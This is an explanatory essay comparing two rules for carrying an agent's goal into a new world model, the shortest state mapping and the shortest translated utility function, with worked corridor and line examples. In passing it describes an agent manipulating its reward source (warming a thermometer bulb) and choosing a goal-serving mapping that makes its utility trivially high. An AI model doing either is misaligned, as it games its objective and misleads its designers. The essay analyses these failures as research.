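# Shortest state mapping or shortest translated utility function: two ways to carry a goal into a new model of the world

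## The problem and the two rules

An ontological shift occurs when an agent replaces its model of the world with a different one while its goal still refers to the states of the old model. The agent may predict events better than before but be unable to tell which of them it should try to bring about. Writers on artificial agents call this problem an "ontological crisis" or "ontology identification". Part of the problem is choosing a rule for carrying the goal into the new model, and two candidate rules rely on simplicity. Under the first, the agent finds the simplest translation of new states into old ones and applies the old goal to the result. Under the second, it looks directly for the simplest new goal that agrees with the old one wherever the two models overlap.

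An ontology, or world model, is the set of states an agent uses to describe the world, together with the rules by which those states change and produce observations. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, distinguishes the computer science sense of "ontology", which concerns how a particular system represents reality, from the philosophical sense, the study of the nature of reality. A state is one complete way the world could be, according to the model. The agent often has to infer the state from what it observes. A utility function assigns a number to each state, higher for states the agent should prefer, and the agent picks the actions it expects to lead to the highest numbers.

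### How a goal loses its definition

Pärnpuu credits de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) with first defining the problem. De Blanc's example is an agent taught classical physics whose goal is to keep a region of space at a particular temperature. In a classical gas, temperature is proportional to the average kinetic energy of the atoms, so a programmer could write a utility function that reads the mass and velocity of every atom in the region, computes the average kinetic energy, and returns 1 if the result falls within a chosen band and 0 otherwise. Suppose the agent then adopts quantum physics. De Blanc points out that atoms are not clearly defined objects in the quantum picture, and the new model may not refer to them at all. No state of the new model then supplies the list of atoms and velocities that the function needs, even though the agent has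 learned nothing that counts against its goal.

Quantum theory has a well-defined notion of temperature, and for the air in a warm room, calculating it from average kinetic energy gives almost the same answer. The two quantities differ in liquid helium near absolute zero, where the atoms keep a good deal of kinetic energy however cold the liquid becomes. An agent that carried over "average kinetic energy" would rate the helium as much warmer than a thermometer shows, while an agent that carried over the thermodynamic quantity would agree with the thermometer. The old goal doesn't determine which agent has carried it over correctly, because the two quantities never differed in the old model.

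Forbidding the agent to change its model would limit it, since, as de Blanc observes, an agent with a fixed ontology is not very powerful. Programmers also cannot rely on writing the utility function once the agent has its final model, because people can assign utilities by hand only to states they understand, and they may not understand a model learned from experience. De Blanc therefore proposes starting the agent with a model its programmers understand, defining the goal in that model, and translating it later. In 2016, Pärnpuu thought programmers could still avoid the problem by intervening manually, but expected this to fail once nobody could foresee what an agent would learn.

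An agent could avoid this problem if its utility function never referred to the states of a model. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical design for a universal learning agent, works this way. In each cycle AIXI chooses an action and receives a percept, which *Quantum AIXI* (2025) defines as an observation together with a reward between 0 and 1. It chooses actions to maximise the expected sum of future rewards, averaged over a very large class of possible environments, with more weight on simpler ones. The sum of rewards stays well defined when AIXI replaces one hypothesis about its environment with another, because every hypothesis predicts the same kind of percept. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI from rewards to a much wider class of utility functions, but these still take the history of actions and percepts as their input, so they avoid the problem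 in the same way.

De Blanc finds the route unsatisfactory because people who build an agent care about how it changes its surroundings, and a reward signal is only a proxy for those changes. Worse, the agent may try to manipulate the system that produces the signal. If the temperature agent took its utility from a thermometer reading, warming the bulb would raise its utility as much as warming the room. The objection seems right for any goal that concerns the outside world, and those are the goals that need a translation rule. The percept-based design can still serve a goal that concerns the agent's inputs, but even then it assumes fixed sensors, because fitting a new camera also changes the set of possible percept sequences.

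### The two rules as minimisation problems

The notation for the models, the utility function and the bridge follows de Blanc. The overlap and its map q come from the *model splintering formalism* discussed below.

| Symbol | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| O0, O1 | old and new ontology | the model on which the programmer defined the goal, and the model the agent now uses |
| U | old utility function | gives a number to each state of O0 |
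| φ | bridge | a function from states of O1 to states of O0, or to probability distributions over them |
| D | overlap | the states of O1 whose old counterpart the agent already knows |
| q | partial map | takes each state in D to its old counterpart |
| V | translated utility function | gives a number to each state of O1 and should carry on U |

In the temperature example, D contains the quantum states of ordinary warm gases, in which atoms behave very nearly like small balls. q maps each of these states to the classical state with matching positions and velocities. D does not include the states of cold liquid helium.

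Write K(φ) for the length in bits of the shortest description of φ, and K(V) likewise. The shortest-bridge rule then has two steps:

φ\* = the φ that minimises K(φ), subject to φ(s) = q(s) for every s in D

V₁(s) = U(φ\*(s)) for every s in O1

If φ\* returns a probability distribution over old states, V₁(s) is the average of U under that distribution. The shortest-utility rule has one step:

V₂ = the V that minimises K(V), subject to V(s) = U(q(s)) for every s in D

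The shortest-bridge rule keeps all of U. The agent searches over maps, and every new state gets its value through some old state, so V₁ can take only values that U already takes, or averages of them. The shortest-utility rule keeps only the values of U on the overlap. The agent searches over utility functions that match those values, and V₂ may otherwise treat a new state in a way that corresponds to no old state, or give it a higher utility than U ever assigned. The first rule counts only the length of the map, while the second counts the length of the whole of V.

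An admissible bridge must at least agree with q on the overlap. Without this requirement, the shortest map would send every new state to a single old state, which is useless. One can also require, for instance, that φ respect the way the states change and the observations they produce; de Blanc chooses his bridge by a test of this kind. The shortest-utility rule, as it stands, has no such extra conditions, so if D is empty, the shortest V is a constant and the agent is indifferent to everything.

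Neither rule has a canonical paper under these names. The first composes U with φ, as de Blanc does, but adds a criterion of length, which he did not use. The second is a stricter version of two earlier proposals. Colthurst (2013), replying to de Blanc, treats φ as known and has the agent pick the most probable utility function compatible with it, where simplicity is one of several grounds for calling a function probable. Stuart Armstrong, in the *model splintering formalism* of 2020, asks for a reward function on the new model that matches the old one on the overlap and has some property of "naturalness or simplicity", but he doesn't specify a measure of either. These authors' arguments therefore apply to the two rules only where they still hold under a strict criterion of length.

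### Measuring the length of a description

The general measure is Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), which Grünwald and Vitányi (2008) define in *Algorithmic Information Theory* as the length of the shortest program that prints x and then halts. A string of ten thousand ones has a small K because a one-line loop prints it. For a string of ten thousand coin tosses, K is almost certainly about ten thousand bits, since no program does much better than listing the tosses. For a function f, K(f) is the length of the shortest program that computes f(x) to any required precision when given x. K(φ) and K(V) above are used in this sense.

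The conditional version, K(x|y), is the length of the shortest program that prints x when given y as input. Let y be the record of ten thousand coin tosses and x the same record with heads and tails exchanged. K(x) is about ten thousand bits, while K(x|y) is the few bits needed to express "exchange heads and tails". Strictly, both rules use the conditional form, because the agent already has its models before the search starts. A bridge may refer to the features of O0 and O1 without defining them, and V may refer to those of O1. The second rule does not supply the old utility function, U, as input, so a V that works by computing U must contain a description of U.

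A two-part code states a rule and then lists the data the rule gets wrong. The best rule minimises the total length of the two parts. For ten thousand ones with a single zero at position 4,217, the rule is "all ones" and the list of errors is one position, which takes 14 bits. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, gives a scientific example, a table of the heights from which someone dropped an object and the times it took to fall. One can compress the table by writing down the coefficients of a second-degree polynomial and the small deviations from it. A polynomial of high enough degree would leave no deviations, but its coefficients would take up more space than they saved.

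As stated, both rules require exact agreement on the overlap, but a two-part version relaxes this. For the shortest-utility rule, the agent would minimise K(V) plus the bits needed to list each state in D where V differs from U(q(s)), along with its correct value. The list preserves the old values while V gives a cleaner rule for all other states, which helps if q contains a few mistakes.

K has two defects as a working tool. The first is that no program can compute it, which Grünwald and Vitányi prove by contradiction. Suppose some program did compute K. Then a short program could take a number m and search for the first string whose complexity is at least m. That program and its input take up at most about 2 log m bits plus a constant, which for large m is far less than m, so the string would have a description shorter than its shortest description. One can still approach K from above.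 *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (Hu, 2025) describes the usual practice, which is to write an explicit program, count its bits, and treat the count as an upper bound that a shorter program might lower. An agent that applied either rule with K itself could therefore have the shortest bridge or the shortest V and be unable to confirm that it was the shortest.

The second defect is that K depends on the programming language. A compiler lets a program in one language run in another, so the two values of K differ by at most the length of the compiler, whatever the string. This constant hardly matters for long strings, but for an example of twenty or thirty bits it can outweigh every difference of interest. Grünwald warns that with small samples the chosen hypothesis may depend on arbitrary details of syntax. His remedy is to replace the general-purpose language with a restricted one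 in which the shortest description can always be found.

### A small language for the examples

The worked examples use a language of that restricted kind. It has eight symbols, which take 3 bits each: the letters a, b, c and d, the operators AND, OR and NOT, and the constant 0. The letters stand for yes-or-no features of the new state, so O1 has up to sixteen states. Operators come before the formulas they apply to, as in AND a b, so brackets are unnecessary and a reader can tell where a formula ends.

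| Formula | Condition | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | never true | 3 |
| a | a holds | 3 |
| NOT 0 | always true | 6 |
| AND a b | both hold | 9 |
| AND a NOT b | a holds without b | 12 |
| AND OR a b NOT AND a b | exactly one of a and b holds | 24 |

A utility function with values 0 and 1 is a single formula. A bridge needs one formula for each yes-or-no feature of the old model, and its length is the sum of their lengths, even if U depends on only one of those features. There are finitely many formulas of any given length, so one can always find the shortest by going through them in order of length.

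The results still depend on which language is chosen. Adding a ninth symbol for "exactly one of" raises the length of each symbol from 3 bits to 4. The last condition in the table then takes 12 bits instead of 24, and AND a b takes 12 instead of 9.

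## The case for the shortest state mapping

An agent carrying a goal into a new model faces a question of fact (which old state does a new state correspond to?) and a question of value (how good is that state?). Under the shortest state mapping rule, the agent has to answer only the question of fact, because the programmer settled the question of value by writing the utility function U. The agent can check its answer against what it observes. De Blanc worked out a procedure of this kind for a small class of models.

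### Matching two models

De Blanc considers only finite state models. At each time step, such a model takes in the agent's action and moves to a hidden state that depends, perhaps randomly, on the action and the previous state. It then produces an observation that depends only on the new state. A model with n states is fully described by an n × n transition matrix T(x) for each action x and an output matrix A. Each column of T(x) gives the probabilities of the next state from one starting state. A has a row for each observation and a column for each state. The available actions and observations stay the same when the agent changes models.

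The bridge φ is a matrix too. Each column belongs to one new state and holds a probability distribution over old states. De Blanc adds a second matrix in the opposite direction, from old states to distributions over new ones, and calls it φ⁻¹, although it need not be a true inverse. He has three requirements for φ:

1. It should depend only on the structure of the two models, so the labels on the states are irrelevant.
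2. If the models are isomorphic, meaning that they differ only in their labels, φ should be the relabelling that turns one into the other.
3. If they are nearly isomorphic, φ should nearly be such a relabelling.

The third does the work in practice. Both models describe the same reality, so he expects them to resemble it and therefore each other.

He measures the resemblance using bisimulation, an idea from computer science that means each model can simulate the other. If φ translates a new state into the old model, the old model predicts the effect of an action, and φ⁻¹ translates that prediction back, the result should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and the translated states should also produce nearly the same observations.

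"Close" here refers to the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For a true distribution p and an approximation r it is

D(p‖r) = Σ p(i) log₂( p(i) / r(i) )

The Kullback-Leibler divergence of p from r is the average number of extra bits needed to record outcomes drawn from p with a code designed for r. If the new model gives cell 4 a probability of 1 and the translated old model gives it 0.715, the divergence is log₂(1/0.715), or 0.48 bits. If the translated model gives zero probability to something that can happen, the divergence is infinite. To compare two matrices, de Blanc adds up the divergences between their corresponding columns.

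The formula he prints has a slip in the terms for observations. It compares A1 with φ⁻¹A0φ, but A0φ already yields distributions over observations, and φ⁻¹ only translates states. His text asks for A0φ to be close to A1 and for A1φ⁻¹ to be close to A0, so the intended sum is

Σₓ D( T1(x) ‖ φ⁻¹ T0(x) φ ) + D( A1 ‖ A0 φ ) + Σₓ D( T0(x) ‖ φ T1(x) φ⁻¹ ) + D( A0 ‖ A1 φ⁻¹ )

The products apply from right to left. De Blanc uses hill-climbing to search for the φ and φ⁻¹ that minimise the sum. The search starts from random values and makes small changes that lower the sum until no small change does. It can end at a local optimum, where the sum is lower than at neighbouring points but not the lowest possible. He describes the method as ad hoc and as requiring too much computation for large models.

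### A corridor that grows from four cells to five

In his example, the agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and it stays where it is if it moves into an end wall. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so U = (0, 0, 0, 1). The agent then discovers that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc thinks it should most plausibly still go to the right end. With some stretching, he would also accept the cell one step short of it, since the corridor is longer than expected.

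Hill-climbing led to several local optima, and the best bridge from ten runs was this one:

| | New cell 1 | New cell 2 | New cell 3 | New cell 4 | New cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cell 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Multiplying U by this matrix picks out the matrix's last row, so the new utilities are (0, 0, 0, 0, 1) and the agent heads for the right end of the longer corridor. This goal translates cleanly because only one cell in each model produces the right-end observation, and a bridge that sent new cell 5 anywhere but the old right end would predict the wrong observation.

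The three inner cells all look the same, so only their transitions distinguish them. New cell 3 has no counterpart, and its probability splits almost evenly between old cells 2 and 3. Because the corridor is symmetric, every bridge has a mirror image with exactly the same score, so nothing in the models' structure could justify sending the middle cell to the left instead of the right. De Blanc observes that translating a state and then translating it back nearly recovers it. This is true at the ends, but new cell 3 comes back as itself with probability only 0.276 and as each of its neighbours with probability about 0.36.

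The problem appears when the goal concerns an inner cell. Suppose U = (0, 0, 1, 0), so the agent wants to be in the third of four cells, one step from the right end. Composing U with the published bridge gives the bridge's third row, (0, 0, 0.496, 1, 0). A person who understood the goal as "one step from the right end" would write (0, 0, 0, 1, 0).

The extra 0.496 changes what the agent does. The agent cannot stand still in an inner cell, because it can only move left or right. If it adds up utility over time, the best it could do in the old corridor was to enter cell 3 on every second step, and it had no preference about which side to step out on. In the new corridor, moving back and forth between cells 4 and 5 earns an average of 0.5 per step, while moving between cells 4 and 3 earns 0.748. The agent now prefers to step out into cell 3, although neither its old goal nor anything it learned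 about the corridor supports that preference.

### What a length criterion adds

Two bridges use no probabilities. One sends new cells 3, 4 and 5 to old cells 2, 3 and 4, so the inner-cell goal becomes (0, 0, 0, 1, 0), as the person intended. The other differs only in sending new cell 3 to old cell 3, so the goal becomes (0, 0, 1, 1, 0). Each takes one short rule to state, "subtract 1 from every cell above 2" for the first and "subtract 1 from every cell above 3" for the second.

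These bridges fit the models almost as well as the published one. With the corrected formula, the published pair of matrices scores 9.9 bits (lower is better), and either of the simple bridges scores 10.5 bits with the best choice of φ⁻¹. Writing a probability to three decimal places takes about 10 bits, so a criterion that counts length as well as fit would reject 0.503, which improves the fit by only 0.6 bits. The criterion might still allow an exact half, which is also short to describe and scores 9.8 bits, slightly better than the published bridge. To rule out blends, an agent has to restrict itself to bridges that return a single old state. Even then, length does not decide between the two simple bridges, because their descriptions differ only in one digit. The agent would need more information, such as the fact that the programmer counted cells from the right.

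The mapping's length matters more when the models are large. Suppose the old corridor has a thousand cells and the new one a million. A table that lists an old cell for every new cell takes about 10 bits per entry, or 10 million bits. The rule "divide by a thousand and round up" takes perhaps a few dozen bits. De Blanc's search treats every entry of φ as a free number, so it does not favor the rule over a table that fits equally well. A table with that much freedom can seem to match a great deal of structure that the new model doesn't have, and philosophers of mind have argued for decades about how much.

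### Putnam's rock

Hilary Putnam claimed in *Representation and Reality* (1988) that every ordinary open system implements every finite automaton, a machine with a finite number of states and a rule for which state comes next. According to Shagrir's summary in *Computation, Implementation, Cognition*, John Searle similarly claimed that the wall behind him implements the word processor WordStar. If they were right, a computational description of a brain would apply equally to a rock.

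Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, explains Putnam's argument using a rock observed from 12:00 to 12:07 and an automaton that alternates between states A and B. The rock is never in the same total physical condition twice, because radiation and gravity from its surroundings keep changing it. We can call its conditions during the first minute s1, during the second s2, and so on up to s7. If we then define A as "s1 or s3 or s5 or s7" and B as "s2 or s4 or s6", the rock goes through ABABABA under this map, just as the automaton does. Different groupings would produce any of the other 127 seven-step sequences of A and B.

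Chalmers replies that an implementation has to reproduce the automaton's rule, and the map reproduces only a single run. If the rock were in state A, however it got there, it would have to go to B. Putnam's rock fails because a slightly different breeze at 12:03 might have put it in a condition that belongs to neither group. It also fails for any state of the automaton that doesn't come up during the seven minutes, since the map doesn't specify what the rock would do in that state. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, answers with a weaker claim, that over a finite period every open system implements the trace of an automaton executing a program. This is compatible with what Chalmers concedes. When an agent changes models, a bridge fitted only to its own history may likewise reproduce that history and nothing else. De Blanc's sum avoids this because it runs over every action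 in every state, including those the agent has never tried.

Testing every transition is still too weak in some cases, as Chalmers shows against his own first reply. He adds a clock and a dial to the rock. The clock steps reliably through a series of states whatever happens around it, and the dial stays wherever someone sets it. Any system with both parts implements every automaton that takes no input. The clock supplies reliable transitions, and the spare dial settings supply the states that the actual run never reaches. Automata with inputs are harder to match, but a system that has a dial and records all its inputs implements every automaton with the same relation of inputs to outputs. Such a system would count as testing numbers for primality even if it printed 0 whatever it received, because a primality tester can also be built to print 0 at every step.

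The same trick works on an agent's models. Suppose each new state includes a record of all the agent's actions. A bridge could read the record, run the old model on it, and return the resulting state. Translated states would then always move as the old model predicts. The bridge would also be short, because the agent already has the old model and its description doesn't add to the bridge's length. Only the observations reveal the problem. After three steps from the left end, the old corridor model puts the agent at the right end, while its sensor still shows neither end. So a length criterion has to be combined with a test against observations.

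Chalmers's own solution requires internal structure. He describes a system's state as a list of components, each in a separate physical region, and requires every component to change as the automaton prescribes, whatever states the others are in. Sham implementations of such automata are possible only in systems that grow exponentially. With three components, the system triples in size at each step, and after a hundred steps it is about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size. He concedes that such systems are logically possible and suggests excluding them with a "uniformity" clause requiring a single causal mechanism to underlie each transition, but he leaves the details open.

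Limiting a mapping's description length is one way to make uniformity precise. The forum post *Refuting Searle’s wall, Putnam’s rock, and Johnson’s popcorn* points out that by Putnam's logic a list of consecutive integers implements any computation, because step N can be paired with the integer N, and that such a mapping only lists the steps. That list grows with every step of the run, while a working computer's map from voltages to symbols stays the same length because the same map applies at every step. Chalmers sets aside the complaint that Putnam's groupings are unnatural, because he sees no objective line between natural and unnatural states and thinks that having a mind should be an objective matter. An agent choosing a bridge only needs a fixed language in which to count bits, and it can tolerate some arbitrariness in choosing that language.

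### Unrestricted maps in neural networks

Researchers who study neural networks have run into the same difficulty with real systems. In causal abstraction, they try to show that a network carries out an algorithm by finding an "alignment map" between the network's internal activations and the algorithm's variables. The activations correspond to the new model's states and the variables to the old model's. Most work allows only linear maps, but the definition doesn't require this. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens without the restriction.

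For any network and any algorithm, some alignment map provably makes the two match perfectly if five assumptions hold. The possible inputs must be countable, as finite strings of text are. No layer of the network may lose information about the input. At every layer, some pattern of activation must lead to each possible output. The network must be large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the order the algorithm computes them. The network must also solve the task, so that its answers agree with the algorithm's.

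The experiments test whether training can find such maps. Sutter and colleagues run a network on one input, translate its activations, swap in part of the translated activations from a second input, translate back, and let the network finish. They count how often its answer matches the algorithm's after the same swap. They compare three kinds of map: the identity, which uses individual neurons as they are; a linear map; and a reversible neural network, which they can make more complex by adding layers.

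The first task was to decide whether the vectors in two pairs are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. On a small trained network, the linear maps matched the algorithm much less well in the third layer than in the earlier ones. Non-linear maps did almost perfectly in every layer for two of the three algorithms tested. The most complex map also reached over 80% accuracy on an untrained network with random weights.

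The second task used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, which had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is Juana. The two smallest models never learned to do this, yet non-linear maps could align them with the algorithm too. On randomly initialised models of every size, the match was perfect. In the largest model, an eight-layer map gave an almost perfect match throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task at around step 3,000. Linear maps followed the model's real performance much more closely.

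The maps were evidently computing what the networks could not. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with other names, accuracy was low. A good fit on familiar cases is therefore little evidence for a flexible map, and a bridge should have to predict cases that weren't used to choose it.

These results support limiting a bridge's complexity, but they don't show where to set the limit. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to trade a map's complexity against its accuracy. They note that an older debate about interpreting networks, which included a proposal to minimise description length, ended without agreement. Requiring the map to be linear isn't a complete safeguard either, since their linear maps sometimes scored higher on the task than the network itself. An agent using the shortest-bridge rule would have to trade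 complexity against accuracy whenever no short bridge fits exactly.

### Choosing the bridge without looking at the goal

The best argument for the rule is that U plays no part in the choice of φ. An agent that picked a bridge with its goal in mind might map every new cell in the corridor to the old right end, and it would then have the maximum utility wherever it stood. Under de Blanc's criterion this bridge has an infinite score, because it predicts that an agent at the left end will see the right end. Choosing the bridge for its fit with the evidence prevents the agent from choosing one because it makes the goal easy to satisfy, and the same bridge works for any other goal defined on the old states.

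The agent can also find out that a proposed bridge is wrong by trying actions and comparing what it sees with the bridge's predictions. It can't test a proposed utility function V this way outside the overlap. If two candidates for V agree on every state with a known counterpart but disagree about the rest, the agent can't learn which is right by observing the world, unless it can ask its programmers. Being able to settle part of the problem by experiment is an advantage for a designer who worries about an agent misreading its instructions.

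How well predictive tests can decide between bridges depends on the agent's sensors. In the temperature example, the agent needs a classical counterpart for liquid helium. It could choose a classical fluid whose atoms move as energetically as the helium atoms really do, or one whose atoms move slowly enough to give the right thermometer reading. An agent with a thermometer will find that the slow fluid predicts better, while an agent that measures the speeds of atoms by scattering neutrons off them will find that the fast one does. Both agents have followed the evidence, but they end up with different goals. The two simple bridges for the corridor are a harder case because they score equally on every test but imply different places for an agent with the inner-cell goal to stand.

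The test is good at ruling out bad mappings but may leave several good ones. That seems enough to justify using it wherever the agent can find a mapping at all. It doesn't justify trusting the shortest mapping that passes, particularly when the mappings that pass lead to different actions.

### A system that translates new scenes into old ones

*ASPECT* (Palattuparambil, Karimpanal and Rana, 2026) shows what can be gained by translating states, although it carries over a policy, a rule for choosing actions, and not a utility function. It starts with an agent that has learned one task, such as picking up a blue box and avoiding a green ball. In a new scene with a yellow toy duck, a language model rewrites a caption of the scene in terms of the old task, so that the duck becomes a blue box at the same distance and angle. An image generator then redraws the scene from the new caption while keeping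 its layout, and the agent responds to the redrawn picture as it learned to.

The experiments used a three-dimensional room (MiniWorld), a flat grid (MiniGrid) and a simulation of handling fragile objects. Each score is the average number of successes out of ten, over five runs, with objects or combinations of properties that the agent had not encountered in training.

| Method | MiniWorld | MiniGrid | Fragile objects |
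|---|---|---|---|
| Old policy, no translation | 2.8 | 0.0 | 2.8 |
| ASPECT | 8.4 | 9.4 | 9.6 |
| Old policy, briefly retrained | 8.0 | 7.2 | 6.6 |
| Old policy, fully retrained | 10.0 | 9.6 | 9.8 |

The brief retraining took between 10,000 and 50,000 steps in the new environment, and ASPECT used none. Most of the tests relied on clean captions filled in from sensor data. The MiniWorld results were about as good with looser captions from a vision model, but the researchers had to check those captions and regenerate or edit the inaccurate ones.

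Palattuparambil and colleagues also derive a limit on the harm from an inexact translation. If the redrawn state is always within ε of the ideal one, the loss in expected return is at most 2LQε/(1 − γ). L measures how sharply the old policy's choices change between nearby states, Q is the largest value any action can have, and γ is the weight on each future step relative to the one before. With γ at 0.99, this limit is 200LQε, so the guarantee is weak unless the translation is very accurate. It also holds only if an ideal translation exists. In practice, the image generator sometimes distorted objects seen from very close up or failed to draw the translated object. The researchers also warn that a wrong translation by the language model could lead to behaviour the user didn't intend.

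ASPECT also resembles the shortest-bridge rule in that it instructs the language model to change only what is necessary. But the language model is given both the old task and the new one, so the goal can influence its translation. This matters most in the tests where the old target became something to avoid. Without translation, the MiniWorld agent kept picking up the blue box, 8.2 times out of ten. With ASPECT, it picked up the duck 8.4 times and the box 0.2 times, because the language model redescribed the box as a green ball, which the agent had learned to avoid. A translation chosen only for its fit with the scene would still have described the box as a blue box. These tests are no evidence against a bridge chosen without reference to the goal, because they changed the task itself, which doesn't happen in an ontological shift. But ASPECT's success in them came partly from information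 that the shortest-bridge rule deliberately excludes.

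## The case for the shortest translated utility function

A bridge can correctly match each new state to an old state and still give the agent a utility function that nobody wanted. Thomas Colthurst (2013) raised this objection to de Blanc in a short online post, which later reappeared on the forum LessWrong.

Colthurst also has a smaller complaint, that de Blanc's agent has to construct the bridge φ at all. He thinks the evidence that leads an agent to change its model will almost always suggest the mapping too. For instance, special relativity limited relative velocities to the speed of light and also included a rule for combining them. Under that rule, two velocities of half the speed of light combine to 0.8 times the speed of light, while everyday velocities combine to almost their ordinary sum. He therefore treats φ as given and asks what the agent should do with it.

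### A line with ten times as many positions

Suppose the agent believes it is on a line with positions 0 to 9. Its utility function is U(x) = x, so it wants to get as far along the line as it can. It then learns that there are a hundred positions, 0 to 99, and that each old position covers ten new ones. The bridge is φ(x) = floor(x/10), which divides by ten and rounds down to a whole number.

Composing U with φ gives V₁(x) = floor(x/10), a step function that assigns 0 to positions 0 to 9, 1 to positions 10 to 19, and so on up to 9 for positions 90 to 99. The agent gains 1 by moving from 89 to 90 and nothing from the next nine steps, so it has no reason to continue to 99. With x/10, utility rises by 0.1 at every step and the agent goes all the way to 99, which Colthurst thinks is closer to what it really wants.

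He compares the staircase to aliasing in signal processing, the kind of distortion that makes a diagonal line look jagged on a coarse screen. Engineers can smooth such a signal by removing its high frequencies, but this only works if the states sit naturally in an ordinary space with distances, and the states of a world model may not. Colthurst's more general proposal is "Bayesian anti-aliasing". The agent starts with a prior, meaning a probability for every possible utility function, and chooses

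V = the most probable utility function, subject to: for every old state k, the average of V(x) over all x with φ(x) = k equals U(k)

The old utility function fixes the average over each group of new states, and the prior decides how V varies within the group.

### Three grounds for the prior

Colthurst suggests three properties that could make a utility function more probable, the first of which is smoothness. Two states are nearby if the agent's actions can take it from one to the other, and nearby states should have similar utilities. The staircase jumps by a full unit at nine of the line's 99 steps and is flat at the other 90, while x/10 changes by the same small amount at every step. Smoothness is a sensible default for an agent moving along a line, but it would be a bad one for an agent on a roof, where one more step can change the outcome completely.

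The second is symmetry. If the new states can be rearranged without changing how the agent's actions work, V should preferably stay the same under the rearrangement. For example, the agent might discover that its line has two lanes and that swapping them makes no difference to what its actions do. Symmetry would then favour a V that assigns both lanes the same values.

The third is simplicity, which for Colthurst means that a short and fast program can compute V. The shortest-utility rule requires only that the program be short. If the prior halves the probability of a function for every extra bit in its description, the most probable function is also the shortest, and Colthurst's search reduces to minimising K(V). K doesn't measure running time, which matters in practice because an agent making plans has to evaluate V for many outcomes and can't use a program that takes a year for each.

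Dropping symmetry as a separate criterion matters little, because a V that treats the two lanes alike doesn't need to mention lanes and is usually shorter. Dropping smoothness matters more, because a very short function can still jump, for example by rounding down.

Colthurst calls the source of the prior "meta-preferences", though he admits that naming it doesn't tell anyone how to construct it. He makes the designer responsible for supplying good meta-preferences, including for cases such as a resource the old model never contained. He uses himself as a warning, since evolution gave him goals like "eat sugar" and "fear spiders" and a brain mostly convinced that the world is a quantum wave-function, but no adequate way to translate those goals into preferences over wave-functions.

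### Checking the averages

Colthurst's preferred answer, x/10, doesn't satisfy his constraint. The ten new positions in group k run from 10k to 10k + 9 and average 10k + 4.5, so x/10 averages k + 0.45 over the group, but the constraint requires k. Subtracting the difference gives (x − 4.5)/10, which satisfies it. The slip is harmless, because adding a constant to a utility function changes none of the agent's preferences, even between gambles.

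The staircase satisfies the constraint as well, since it equals k throughout group k. Only the prior can rule it out.

The shortest-utility rule uses exact agreement on the overlap instead of averages. Suppose the agent knows the old counterparts of only the multiples of 10, with q(10k) = k. The table compares the three functions, counting each letter, number and operation as one symbol.

| Utility function | Symbols | Value at 10k | Average over group k | Choice between 90 and 99 |
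|---|---|---|---|---|
| x/10 | 3 | k | k + 0.45 | 99 |
| floor(x/10) | 4 | k | k | indifferent |
| (x − 4.5)/10 | 5 | k − 0.45 | k | 99 |

Under exact agreement, the first two functions qualify and the shorter is x/10, as Colthurst would want. Under his averaging constraint, the last two qualify, so an agent that replaced his prior with length alone would choose the shorter one, the staircase, which he was trying to avoid.

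Both results depend on a difference of one symbol. Many programming languages have whole-number division as a basic operation, and in those the staircase also takes three symbols and ties with x/10. If the agent knew the counterparts of all hundred positions, only the staircase would match them exactly. Colthurst's example is therefore a better argument for smoothness than for brevity, and it supports the shortest-utility rule only if the overlap is small and the staircase takes more symbols than x/10 in the chosen language.

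With other goals, the choice of constraint affects what the agent does. If U(x) = x², requiring exact agreement at the multiples of 10 allows x²/100, which rises along the whole line. Requiring the right averages instead leaves only one quadratic function, (x² − 9x + 12)/100. It falls from 0.12 at position 0 to −0.08 at positions 4 and 5, then rises back to 0.12 at position 9. An agent with this function would rather stay at position 0 than move four steps to the right, although its old goal always favoured moving right.

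### Where an averaging constraint could come from

Colthurst gives no argument for the averages, but there is one in decision theory. London and Mohseni study agents that come to describe their options in finer detail in *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025). In their opening example, an arborist and a baker both claim a rare orange and see only two options, dividing it or fighting over it. On reflection, they notice that they could divide it in different ways. The arborist mainly wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, so one of the divisions is better for both than the vague "divide the orange" they started with.

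London and Mohseni require a rational agent to obey a "refinement reflection principle". If an option A splits into two finer options, then

U₀(A) = E[ q·u₁ + (1 − q)·u₂ ]

Here u₁ and u₂ are the utilities the agent will give the finer options after thinking about them, and q is the probability it will then give the first option, assuming A. E is the agent's expectation before this thinking. If the agent expected A to turn out better than its current value, it would already have reason to value A more highly.

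The weights in this formula are probabilities, whereas Colthurst weights every new position equally. Suppose the agent always approached from the left and usually stopped on entering a group. It might then give the multiple of 10 a probability of 0.91 and each of the other nine positions 0.01. The average of x/10 over group k would exceed k by 0.045, a tenth of the previous discrepancy. If all the probability were on the multiples of 10, the averaging constraint would require exact agreement at those points. So the two constraints reflect different beliefs about where within an old state the agent used to be.

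However, the principle supports a weaker requirement than Colthurst's. It constrains the values the agent expects before refining its options, but the values the agent arrives at can be higher or lower. Colthurst's V has to match the old value exactly, no matter what the agent learns from the new model. The arborist and the baker found a way of dividing the orange that was better than they had expected, and no principle requires them to lower the values of the other ways to keep the average the same.

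London and Mohseni also prove that, under broad conditions, refining one's values before acting has strictly positive expected utility, provided the agent thinks the finer options might differ in value. This supports choosing the shortest translated utility function. Under (x − 4.5)/10, an agent that could previously aim only for old position 9, worth 9, can now aim for position 99, worth 9.45. Under the staircase, it gets 9 anywhere in the last group. Composing U with a map to single old states guarantees that the agent gains nothing from distinctions within an old state.

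### Whether a probabilistic bridge removes the staircase

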